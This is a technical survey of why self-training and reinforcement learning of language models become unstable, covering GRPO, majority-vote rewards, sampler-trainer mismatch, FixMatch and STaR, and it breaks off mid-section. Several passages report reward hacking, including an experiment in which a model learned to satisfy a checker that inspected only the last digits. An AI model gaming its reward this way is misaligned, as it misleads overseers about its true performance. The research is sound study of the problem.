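# Training instability in self-training and reinforcement learning of large language models

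## The training loop and what it means for it to be unstable

In self-training and reinforcement learning of large language models, training instability is the tendency of a training run to stop improving the model or to damage it. Developers apply these methods after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text that people wrote. The model answers a set of problems, a scoring procedure marks the answers, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more probable. The approach has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. Its weakness is that the model generates its own training data. Each update changes the model that produces the next batch, so an error in one batch can affect later ones.

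### One turn of the loop

Each step begins with a batch of prompts, such as mathematics problems. The language model is called a policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt, built one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A program called the sampler draws several responses, or rollouts, from the policy for each prompt, and a scoring procedure gives every rollout a label or a reward. A second program, the trainer, uses these labels or rewards to update the model's weights and passes the new weights back to the sampler. *DORA* (2026), which describes a system for running this loop at scale, divides each step into the same stages of rollout, reward preparation and training.

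The batches are large. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 768 rollouts per batch, in their standard mathematics runs. They ran the sampler and the trainer on separate groups of processors, and their longest run lasted 7,400 steps.

Three versions of the loop recur in the literature. In each round of the oldest and simplest, the model generates many responses, a filter discards some, and ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the rest. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a form of this called rejection sampling fine-tuning, which keeps only responses with a correct final answer. It leaves bad responses out of training rather than training the model to avoid them. Online reinforcement learning also uses the bad responses, lowering their probability, and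 samples new responses after every update or every few updates.

The other two versions are both online and differ in where the reward comes from. With verified rewards, a program compares the response with a known solution or runs its code against tests. A majority-vote reward comes from the model's own responses, with no outside check. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, sampled 32 responses to each problem, took the most frequent final answer as the pseudo-label, and gave a reward of 1 to every response that agreed with it and 0 to the others.

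### From rewards to an update

The quantity that reinforcement learning tries to raise is the average reward over prompts and responses, written J. Its gradient is the direction of weight change in which J rises fastest, and the standard expression for it is the policy gradient:

∇J = E[ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ], where A(x, y) = r(x, y) − E[ r(x, y′) ]

Here x is a prompt, y a response sampled from the policy π, r the reward, y′ any other response the policy might have given to the same prompt, and E an average. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes y more probable. The advantage A is how much better y scored than the policy's average on that prompt. A positive advantage raises y's probability and a negative one lowers it. Subtracting the average leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes its estimate less noisy.

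An algorithm must estimate the policy's average reward on a prompt, because the true value is unknown. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second network of similar size to do this. Shao and colleagues removed that network in group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward to get the group-centred reward. It then divides the group-centred reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step that some later variants omit.

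Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and four rollouts end in 408, 398, 398 and 418. The correct answer is 408. The table gives the group-centred advantages, before any division, under a verified reward and under a majority-vote reward.

| Final answer | Verified reward | Advantage | Majority-vote reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 (correct) | 1 | +0.75 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.25 | 1 | +0.50 |
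| 398 | 0 | −0.25 | 1 | +0.50 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.50 |

With the verified reward, the group mean is 0.25, and the update makes the correct response more probable and the other three less probable. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.43, would scale the advantages to +1.73 for the correct response and −0.58 for each of the others. With the majority-vote reward, the update for the same four responses makes the only correct one less probable and 398 more probable, so 398 is more likely to win the next vote.

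If all four responses had ended in 398, every reward would have equalled the group mean and every advantage would have been zero, whichever reward applied. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate that if a policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G responses is all right or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. At a success rate of 25% and four responses, that is 32% of groups. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, they put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight. Much of the sampling therefore teaches the model nothing, since it learns only from groups in which its answers disagree.

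### Entropy, KL divergence and the reference model

Entropy measures how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities p are, and equals −Σ p log p. The entropy at a position is 0.69 if the model gives two tokens 50% each, and 0.06 if it gives them 99% and 1%. As entropy falls, rollouts become more alike, which produces more unanimous groups.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), measures how far a distribution P is from another distribution Q. It is zero only when the two are identical. Its value depends on the order of the distributions. In the example just given, the divergence of the 99/1 distribution from the 50/50 one is 0.64, while the divergence of the 50/50 distribution from the 99/1 one is 1.61.

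Researchers use KL divergence to compare two different pairs, so a report of "rising KL" is ambiguous unless it names the pair. The first pair is the model being trained and the reference model, a frozen earlier copy. Shao and colleagues subtracted this divergence, multiplied by 0.04, from the objective to keep the model being trained near its starting point. Shafayat and colleagues used a multiplier of 0.001, and Khatri and colleagues omitted the penalty. The second pair is the sampler and the trainer running the same weights. Their divergence should be zero, and a positive value indicates a numerical fault.

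### What counts as instability

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, call training stable when the training reward and benchmark scores improve steadily and the model's internal state, which they track through entropy and the sampler–trainer divergence, changes smoothly. This describes a healthy run well but sets no threshold for an unhealthy one. For training that rewards short answers, *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) classes a run as collapsed when accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 or more consecutive steps and the average length of the reasoning drops below a limit, such as 500 tokens on one mathematics benchmark. The length condition suits only that kind of training, but the requirement that the drop in accuracy persist is more widely useful because it prevents one bad measurement from counting as a collapse.

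Plotting two curves against training steps makes most cases clearer. One is the training reward, and the other is accuracy on held-out problems whose true answers the experimenter knows. Four patterns are worth telling apart.

Noise moves the curves up and down around an unchanged trend, and the size of the movement it can explain depends mostly on the test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was largest on two competition sets of 30 and 40 questions, where a single answer is worth about three points. Larger tests reduce this noise. Khatri and colleagues held out 1,000 problems and sampled 16 responses to each every 100 steps, which limits the sampling error to about 0.4 points. Repeating the training adds more variation,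 though often not much. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation across three runs of the same programming experiment was at most half a point for a 32-billion-parameter model and roughly 0.7 to 1 point for a 7-billion-parameter model. A five-point dip would therefore be evidence of trouble on the 1,000-problem set, but not on a single pass through 30 questions.

In drift, the training reward rises slowly or stays level and held-out accuracy is flat or slips, while some other property of the responses, such as their length or their divergence from the reference model, keeps moving in one direction. Small drifts are hard to distinguish from noise. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a run in which 137 of 150 steps carried no learning signal and the true reward "drifts" from 0.731 to 0.714. The stated margins on those figures, 0.020 and 0.024, are both wider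 than the change, so the true reward may not have changed.

In reward hacking, reward rises while accuracy falls or at least fails to rise with it. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed runs, mentions one in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. To see how this can happen, let p be the share of responses that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct response, accuracy is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.60 to 0.90 while q rises from 0.20 to 0.60, the average reward rises by half, but accuracy falls from 0.48 to 0.36.

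Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, deliberately produced an extreme case. They asked a small language model to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, but their checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% wrong responses that the checker would accept, and 40% that it would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the responses were correct. In a simpler simulation by the same researchers, the outcome depended on how many of the accepted responses were wrong at the start. Accuracy fell throughout when half were wrong, rose and then fell when 30% were, and improved along with the reward when 10% were.

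The more general result explains why the plot needs its second curve. A run records the same rewards, gradients and probabilities whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, because correctness affects training only through the checker. A monitor that reads only this record cannot guarantee that it will detect the errors, however complete the record is, so someone must also compare at least some responses with the truth.

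Collapse is a large loss of true performance from which the run does not recover. Training reward and true performance often fall together. In an experiment from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model improved until about step 280, after which its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its validation reward from 0.293 to 0.067. A run can also collapse while its training reward rises, as when a model trained on its own majority vote gives nearly the same answer to every problem. This is also reward hacking, because the reward rises while true performance falls.

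A claim that a method is stable holds only for the length of run that someone has tried. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) catalogued failures in large runs on Huawei's processors and report in *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* that faults often appear only after prolonged training. Khatri and colleagues found that some design choices became unstable beyond about 3,500 to 4,000 processor-hours, a small fraction of the 100,000 that their longest run used.

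### Three sources of trouble

The shape of the curves narrows down the cause but doesn't identify it conclusively. Wang and colleagues observed that similar symptoms can have different causes and that one cause can produce different symptoms. Most of the failures in this literature come from wrong labels that feed back into training, overly large updates on old samples, or numerical mismatch between the sampler and the trainer.

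Wrong labels do more harm in a loop than in a fixed dataset. In the arithmetic example, a vote for 398 makes that answer more common in the next set of rollouts, which makes the next vote more lopsided. Researchers on semi-supervised learning call this confirmation bias, and it is also a problem for methods such as FixMatch, an image-classification technique that trains only on confident pseudo-labels. An outside checker weakens the feedback but does not remove it if the checker accepts some wrong answers. Moya and colleagues show that accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so a larger share of errors pushes the model more strongly towards making them, other things equal.

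The remaining two sources concern the update itself, and they can do damage even when every label is right. The policy gradient assumes that the responses came from the very model that the trainer is updating. In practice a trainer often splits one large batch into several smaller ones and updates the model after each, so the later portions come from an older version. Systems that sample and train at the same time widen the gap further; *DORA* measures this staleness as the difference between version numbers and places an upper limit on it. Algorithms compensate with the importance ratio, a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the sampler produced it. Zheng and colleagues split this ratio into two factors:

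π_new / μ_old = (π_old / μ_old) × (π_new / π_old)

Here the sampler computes the probability μ and the trainer computes the probability π, while "old" and "new" mark the version of the weights. The first factor would equal 1 if the two programs agreed, and any departure from 1 is training-inference mismatch. The second factor reflects staleness.

Small departures from 1 matter because responses are long. The ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios. If each were 1.001, the product would be 2.7 after 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 after 10,000. Products this large make the exact correction unusable, so common algorithms correct each token separately. Zheng and colleagues show that the per-token correction approximates the true gradient only while both factors stay close to 1. The usual way to limit staleness is clipping, which blocks the update for tokens whose probability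 has already moved too far.

The mismatch between the sampler and the trainer exists before any update, and clipping does not remove it. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions affects the last digits, and samplers and trainers use different orders for speed. The resulting probabilities differ very little on average, but on some tokens they differ by a factor of almost three. To test whether this alone could ruin a run, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* repeated the 30-billion-parameter experiment with a sampler that reproduces the trainer's arithmetic exactly. The deterioration after step 280 did not recur, and validation reward reached 0.534.

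## How self-training, FixMatch and reinforcement learning are related

The problem of wrong labels feeding back into training arose in image classifiers long before it arose in language models. In semi-supervised learning, a classifier trains on a small set of labelled images and a much larger unlabelled set, which it labels itself as it trains. FixMatch, one such method, closely resembles training a language model on its own majority vote. The FixMatch paper also reports experiments that remove the method's parts one at a time, which give unusually direct evidence about which parts keep training stable.

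### How FixMatch works

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, ran most of their tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as ships, cats and aeroplanes. They kept the labels of only 250 training images, or only 40, and hid the rest. Each update used 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images:

1. The classifier predicts the classes of slightly altered labelled images, and the trainer computes the usual loss against the true labels.
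2. For each unlabelled image, the program makes a weakly altered copy by shifting the image a little and flipping it half of the time. The class to which the classifier gives the highest probability becomes the pseudo-label.
3. If that probability is below a threshold of 0.95, the image contributes nothing to the update.
4. If it is above the threshold, the program makes a strongly altered copy, for example by rotating the image, changing its colours and covering a patch of it. The trainer then makes the classifier more likely to give the pseudo-label for this copy.

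The loss adds the two parts:

L = −(1/B) Σ log p(y | weak(x)) − λ · (1/μB) Σ 1[max q ≥ τ] · log p(ŷ | strong(u))

The first sum covers the B labelled images x with true labels y. The second covers the μB unlabelled images u, where q is the set of class probabilities for the weak copy, ŷ is the most probable class and τ is the threshold. The term in square brackets equals 1 if the image passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. Sohn and colleagues set λ, the weight of the second sum, to 1. Few unlabelled images pass the threshold early in training, so the loss depends mostly on the true labels. As the classifier becomes more confident, more images pass and the pseudo-labels gain influence.

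FixMatch reached an average accuracy of 94.93% with 250 labels and 88.61% with 40. The same network trained on only the labelled images, with the same strong alterations, reached about 58% and 35%. With 40 labels, FixMatch's accuracy varied from 86.7% to 94.5% across five runs that used the same labelled images and differed only in the random seed. With one labelled image per class, accuracy depended heavily on which images were chosen. The median was 78% with the most typical examples and 10%, the same as guessing, with the least typical.

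Both strengths of alteration are essential, because the classifier needs an easy version of the image to produce a good label and a hard version to learn from. When Sohn and colleagues used weak alterations for both copies, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%. When they used strong alterations for both, training diverged early.

The threshold made less difference on this dataset. At a threshold of 0.25, every image passed, 6.4% of the pseudo-labels were wrong at the end of training, and the test error was also 6.4%. At 0.95, 98% of images passed, 3.5% of their labels were wrong, and the test error was 4.8%. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced the wrong labels to 2.1%, but the test error was slightly higher, at 5.1%. A high threshold excludes more images on harder problems. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, *Boosting Semi-Supervised Learning by Exploiting All Unlabeled Data* (Chen,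 Tan and colleagues, 2023) reported that only 58% of images passed FixMatch's threshold after 200,000 updates and 84% at the end of training.

Some of the largest effects in FixMatch's experiments came from training settings unrelated to the labels. Momentum is the share of each update that the optimiser carries over into the next. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 increased the error from 4.8% to 22%, and raising it to 0.999 increased the error to 84%. A badly chosen penalty on large weights could raise the error by ten percentage points or more. A failed self-training run is therefore weak evidence that the pseudo-labels were at fault.

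### Confirmation bias and the older remedies

A confidence threshold works only while confidence is correlated with accuracy, and training on wrong labels weakens that correlation. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) tracked this confirmation bias in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* by measuring how certain a classifier was about the images it got wrong. Its certainty about these images rose sharply during training.

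Their experiment also shows that a few true labels can reduce the error substantially. With 500 labelled images in CIFAR-10, a random batch of 100 contains about one true label, and plain self-training without a threshold had an error of 52.4%. Guaranteeing at least 16 labelled images in each batch reduced the error to 35.1%. Mixup alone, which discourages extreme confidence by training the network on blends of two images and their labels, reduced it to 32.1%. Combining the two reduced it to 13.7%, but raising the minimum to 64 labelled images increased it to 19.4%. A different network trained with mixup and the minimum of 16 still had an error of 29.5%.

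Arazo and colleagues also had to keep the network from assigning every image to the same class, which can reduce its loss early in training. They added a penalty for average predictions that deviated from an even distribution over the classes. A language model trained with majority voting can similarly increase its reward by collapsing to a single answer.

Mean Teacher changes the source of the labels instead. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, keep two copies of a network. The student learns by gradient descent, while the teacher supplies the targets and changes only by averaging:

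θ′ₜ = α θ′ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) θₜ

Here θ are the student's weights, θ′ are the teacher's, and t is the update number. With α = 0.999, each update moves the teacher 0.1% of the way towards the student, and the influence of a past student's weights halves about every 700 updates. Averaging largely cancels errors that come and go between updates, but the teacher eventually acquires any error that the student makes consistently.

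On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, Mean Teacher had an error of 4.35% with 250 labels. The same network had an error of 9.69% when it supplied its own targets directly and 27.77% when it trained only on the labelled images. Good values of α covered only about one order of magnitude, and performance fell quickly outside that range. A slow teacher also does not replace FixMatch's other parts. In Sohn and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, Mean Teacher's error was 32.3% and FixMatch's was 5.1%, although FixMatch takes its labels from the current network and uses averaged weights only for the final evaluation.

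Two later methods deal with classes that are harder than others. A single threshold admits many images from easy classes and few from hard ones, so the hard classes fall further behind. *FlexMatch* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) counts the confident predictions in each class and lowers the threshold for classes with few of them. In its simplest form, a class with half as many confident images as the leading class gets half the threshold, or 0.475 instead of 0.95. This reduced the error from 46.4% to 39.9% on CIFAR-100 with four labels per class, but raised it from 3.8% to 8.2% on SVHN with 40 labels. One likely reason is that some digits appear more often than others in SVHN's house numbers, and the count indicates how well the network has learned a class only if all classes are about equally common.

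Lowering the confidence threshold admits more pseudo-labels but does not correct biased ones. In *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that FixMatch predicts some classes too often even when the labelled and unlabelled images are balanced across classes, partly because it mistakes ships for planes. To correct this, they keep a running average of each class's predicted probability and subtract a multiple of its logarithm from the class's score before choosing the label. With a multiple of 1, this is equivalent to dividing each probability by its class average. Suppose the classifier gives an image a 60% chance of being a plane and a 40% chance of being a ship, while its averages over all images are 20% for planes and 5% for ships. The ratios are 3 and 8, so the label changes from plane to ship. In their tests with another image model,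 raising the confidence threshold could make the imbalance worse, because the model was most confident about the classes it already predicted too often.

### A pseudo-label as a reward

FixMatch raises the probability of a pseudo-label directly, whereas reinforcement learning samples an answer and rewards it if it matches. The two updates are closely related. Let ŷ be the pseudo-label for a prompt and p the probability that the policy answers ŷ. Pseudo-label training raises log p, so its gradient is ∇ log p. In reinforcement learning, a sampled answer earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the average reward J is simply p. Since ∇ log p = ∇p / p,

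∇J = ∇p = p · ∇ log p

The reinforcement learning update therefore points in the same direction as the pseudo-label update on average, multiplied by the policy's confidence in the label.

A language model can reach the same answer through many different responses, so p is the total probability of all responses that end in ŷ. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that ∇ log p is the average of the ordinary fine-tuning gradients over the accepted responses, and rejection sampling fine-tuning estimates this average. The paper describes the common algorithms as increasing different functions of p: log p for rejection sampling, p itself for the basic policy gradient, and approximately 2 arcsin √p for GRPO. GRPO's function comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) when rewards are 0 or 1.

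Conversely, *GFT* (2026) rewrites supervised fine-tuning on an expert's answer as reinforcement learning with a reward for that exact answer and a weight of 1/p.

Suppose a policy gives its leading answer 50% of the time on one prompt and 96% of the time on another. Multiplying by p halves the first update and leaves the second almost unchanged, which on its own would resemble a gentle version of FixMatch's threshold. But ∇ log p also depends on confidence. In a classifier that turns a score for each class into a probability, the gradient of log p with respect to the label's own score is 1 − p, which is 0.5 for the first prompt and 0.04 for the second. The table shows the multiplier and the resulting push on the score, assuming that the labelling copy and the training copy are the same.

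| Method | Multiplier at 0.5 | Multiplier at 0.96 | Push at 0.5 | Push at 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-label, no threshold | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Pseudo-label, threshold 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Reward for matching the label | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.038 |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation | 1.00 | 4.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

With the plain reward, the policy learns about 6.5 times as much from the divided prompt as from the nearly unanimous one. Pseudo-labels are also usually least reliable when votes are divided. FixMatch discards such cases and strongly alters the inputs it keeps, which lets it learn from confident cases. If the classifier's probability for the label drops to 0.60 on the altered copy, the push is 0.40 instead of 0.04. Majority-vote training on a single version of each prompt has neither the filter nor the alterations unless the developer adds them.

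Researchers disagree on which weighting is best. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for log p, which gives more weight to problems that the policy rarely solves. Its estimator divides the summed gradients of correct responses by the number of correct responses rather than all responses. The method outperformed GRPO on every model and task tested, and sometimes needed up to 20 times fewer samples at test time for the same result. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) does the reverse, multiplying the supervised gradient by the model's own probability, and reports more stable updates and better generalisation. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any function to plain p, because all of them have the same optimum and the weighting's effects across many questions are hard to predict.

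The experiments on both sides used correct labels. The case for log p is weaker with pseudo-labels, because a weight of 1/p gives extra influence to answers that won with a small share of the vote.

The derivation also treats the label ŷ as fixed. In majority-vote training, the label comes from the same rollouts that it scores, and it can change whenever the policy does. This matters little when one answer has far more votes than the others, but when two answers are nearly tied, the same response can earn a reward of 1 at one step and 0 at the next.

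### Moving targets in older reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered shifting targets in value learning, where a network estimates how much reward will follow from each state. The network moves its estimate towards a target, the reward it has just received plus its own estimate for the next state, which changes as the network learns. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting loop: the policy determines the data, the data determine the targets, the targets change the network, and the network changes the policy.

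Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto use the term "deadly triad" for the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which can make value estimates grow without limit. With function approximation, states share the weights of one network, so changing one estimate changes others. Bootstrapping means using the network's own estimates as targets. Off-policy data come from a different policy than the one the network is learning about.

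Even a network with one weight can diverge when it learns from its own value estimates on off-policy data. Suppose it estimates the value of a first state as w and of a second state as 2w. There are no rewards, so both true values are zero. The first state leads to the second, and the discount factor is 0.99, so the target for the first state is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w. An update that moves w a tenth of the way to this target makes w 9.8% larger, and the target grows with it. After 50 updates, w is about 107 times its original size. Off-policy data can omit what happens after the second state. Data from the policy itself would include it, and because the target there is zero, those updates would pull w back down.

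Deep Q-learning, which combines value learning with a deep neural network, has all three elements and has still been very successful. One of its safeguards is a target network, a copy of the main network that supplies the targets and changes more slowly. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) studies this remedy theoretically. In the example above, freezing the copy for 50 updates would limit the growth of w to a factor of just under 2, but w could almost double again after the next refresh because the frozen target is still wrong. A slow teacher in self-training has the same benefit and limit. It delays the feedback, which gives other corrections time to act, but it doesn't correct the errors itself.

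Majority-vote training shares much of this structure. A language model is a function approximator, its training targets come from its own votes, and old rollouts are off-policy data. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, attributes the divergence of value learning to the lack of a fixed objective. Majority-vote training also lacks one, since each vote can change which answer is rewarded.

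The results do not carry over as theorems, however. A value estimate can grow without bound, but a vote reward never exceeds 1, so a failed run with vote rewards ends in full confidence rather than divergence. Training on data from the current policy guarantees convergence in the simplest forms of value learning, but it does not stop majority voting from rewarding a wrong answer. GRPO with verified rewards does not bootstrap, because its rewards come from outside the model and it has no value network.

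### Adapting image classifiers without any labels

Unlike FixMatch, which has some true labels in every batch, test-time adaptation uses none. It adapts a trained classifier to images that differ from its training data, such as photographs taken in fog, by updating the classifier's weights as the images arrive. *Tent* (2020) does this by minimising the entropy of the classifier's predictions, which makes each one more confident. Training on the most probable class has a similar effect, so Tent is closely related to self-training and is a clear case of sharpening.

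Tent improved accuracy in short tests. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much longer test, with 7.5 million distorted images per run and distortions that changed gradually. It defined collapse as accuracy falling below that of the original classifier with no adaptation. On the easiest of the test's three settings, the original classifier scored 34.1% and Tent scored 3.9%. CoTTA combined a slow teacher with altered images and reset 0.1% of its weights to their original values at every step, but it still ended at 14.9%. Another method, ETA, scored 43.8% on an older benchmark a tenth as long, but only 1.1% on the middle setting of the new test, where the original classifier scored 17.3%.

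Restoring the original weights every 1,000 updates gave the best results in the series. This method, also called RDumb, scored 49.3% on the easiest setting and 38.9% on the middle one. It worked because ETA reached its best accuracy after about 200 updates and then declined more gradually than it had risen. The main competitor, EATA, added a penalty for moving away from the original weights, much as a KL penalty ties a language model to its reference model. It scored 48.2% and 35.4% on the same settings with the standard network. With a vision transformer instead, EATA scored 38.5% on the middle setting, below the original classifier's 42.0%, while RDumb reached 50.2%.

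*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that the best interval between resets probably differs between tasks. A language model in training loses more from a full reset than an image classifier does. The classifier can relearn how to handle fog in a few hundred updates, but the language model would lose the improvement that the run was meant to produce.

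Press and colleagues also looked for a warning sign of collapse. The network's weights grew throughout adaptation, but the explosive growth came only after accuracy had collapsed, too late to serve as a warning.

### Which parts carry over to language models

FixMatch transfers most easily to language tasks with a fixed list of labels. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* (2025) applies it to classifying text for safety, where the confidence threshold and the weakly and strongly altered inputs work as they do in the original method.

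For free-form answers, the share of rollouts that agree on an answer can stand in for confidence, provided that a program can extract and compare the answers. Two correct proofs or essays may have hardly a sentence in common, so a simple count finds no majority. Even where a count is possible, a high vote share can be misleading. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on its own votes on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. Its pseudo-labels were almost all wrong from the start, yet the share of rollouts agreeing with the majority approached 100% while accuracy fell to zero. In a separate test with a different model, training was steadier with 64 rollouts per problem than with 16, but a larger sample only estimates the majority more precisely and does not make it correct.

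A paraphrased prompt can replace FixMatch's altered image, as in Co-rewarding, which checks answers to one wording of a problem against votes on answers to another. Image distortions have known strengths and rarely change what the picture shows, but a paraphrase may be no harder than the original or may accidentally change the answer. Prompts with known answers can replace FixMatch's labelled batch, as in TraPO, which uses them to decide which unlabelled prompts to trust. Many self-training runs have no such prompts, so they are closer to Tent than to FixMatch.

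The main difference between FixMatch and the language-model methods is the training data. FixMatch uses a fixed dataset of images, which stay the same however badly the classifier labels them, and the classifier computes a probability for all ten classes on every image. A language model trains on responses it samples itself. A correct answer with a probability of 1% has only a 28% chance of appearing among 32 rollouts, and at 0.1% the chance is 3%. As training makes a wrong majority answer more common, the correct one may stop appearing, and then no vote or filter can select it.

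| Part of the image method | Counterpart for language models | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images in every batch | Prompts with known answers in every batch | Many runs have none, so nothing outside the model corrects a wrong majority |
| Most probable class as pseudo-label | Most frequent final answer among the rollouts | Open-ended responses have no single answer to count, and the vote can miss rare correct answers |
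| Confidence threshold of 0.95 | Minimum vote share | Training raises the vote share of wrong answers too |
| Weakly altered copy for the label, strongly altered copy for the loss | Original prompt for the vote, paraphrased prompt for the training responses, or the reverse | A paraphrase has no known difficulty and may change the problem |
| Averaged weights, used by Mean Teacher for labels and by FixMatch for evaluation | Slow teacher that generates the votes | The teacher gradually acquires the student's consistent errors |
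| Correction for overproduced classes | Check for the same answer across unrelated prompts | Free-form answers have no fixed list of classes or expected frequencies |
| Fixed collection of unlabelled images | Fixed collection of prompts, with responses sampled from the policy | Each update changes the responses available for the next one |

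## Retraining in rounds on generated text

The slowest form of self-training repeats a cycle of generating text, filtering it and fine-tuning on it, so the model changes only once per round. Because the data stay fixed during a round, an experimenter can inspect them and test each new model before continuing. Errors can still build up from round to round, at a rate that depends mainly on the filter and on whether the original data stay in the training set.

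### Keeping solutions with correct answers

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started from questions with known final answers but almost no worked solutions. Each round has four steps:

1. The model sees about ten worked examples and writes a solution and an answer for every question.
2. The program keeps the solutions that end in the correct answer.
3. For each failed question, the program adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model tries again. The program keeps the successful attempts and deletes the hint before training.
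4. The trainer fine-tunes the original pretrained model on everything kept, and the result generates the next round's solutions.

The hints address a limit of the basic loop, in which the model learns nothing from questions it fails and so stops improving once it solves no new ones. The 6-billion-parameter model in these experiments initially solved under 1% of two-digit additions. One round with hints raised this to 32%, and after 16 rounds its overall accuracy at adding numbers of up to five digits was 89.5%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it reached 72.5% with hints and 68.8% without, compared with 60.0% for the same model fine-tuned on the answers alone. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reached only 10.7%, and the solutions it kept covered 28.7% of the training questions.

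The filter checks only the answer, not the reasoning. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a random guess passes 20% of the time. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied solutions instead of using hints, more of the solutions had correct answers but wrong reasoning. In the addition task, the written steps became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, left out the hints because in early tests the hints led to many correct answers with faulty reasoning. Their method, ReST-EM, samples 32 solutions per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem. It then fine-tunes the base model on the correct solutions, keeping at most ten per problem so that easy problems do not dominate the data.

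On the MATH collection of competition problems, the largest model scored 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many samples scored 40.3%. New samples from an improved model therefore seem more useful than extra samples from the old one, although the gap is small and repeating the runs to measure noise was too expensive. On APPS, a programming collection with about a third as many training problems, most of the gain came in the first round and test accuracy fell in the second. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily on both collections, which suggests overfitting.

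A short calculation shows why the gains should shrink. If the reward r is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, the distribution that round k + 1 tries to reproduce is

p_{k+1}(y | x) ∝ r(x, y) · p_k(y | x)

If fine-tuning matched this target exactly, the first round would remove every wrong response to problems the model can sometimes solve, and applying the same filter again would change nothing. Later rounds help only because fine-tuning is imperfect and because training on some problems makes others solvable.

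Training can also improve accuracy while worsening calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. According to *EpiCaR* (2026), STaR often makes calibration much worse. One plausible reason is that the training data contain only successes, so the model sees no examples of when to be unsure.

### Models that judge their own answers

Many tasks, such as giving advice or summarising a document, have no answer key. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 70B both to write responses and to grade them. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each response out of 5 three times. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair for direct preference optimization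 (DPO), which makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other. Each round started from the model trained in the previous round.

| Measure | After supervised fine-tuning | After one DPO round | After two DPO rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average response length, relative to the first model | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

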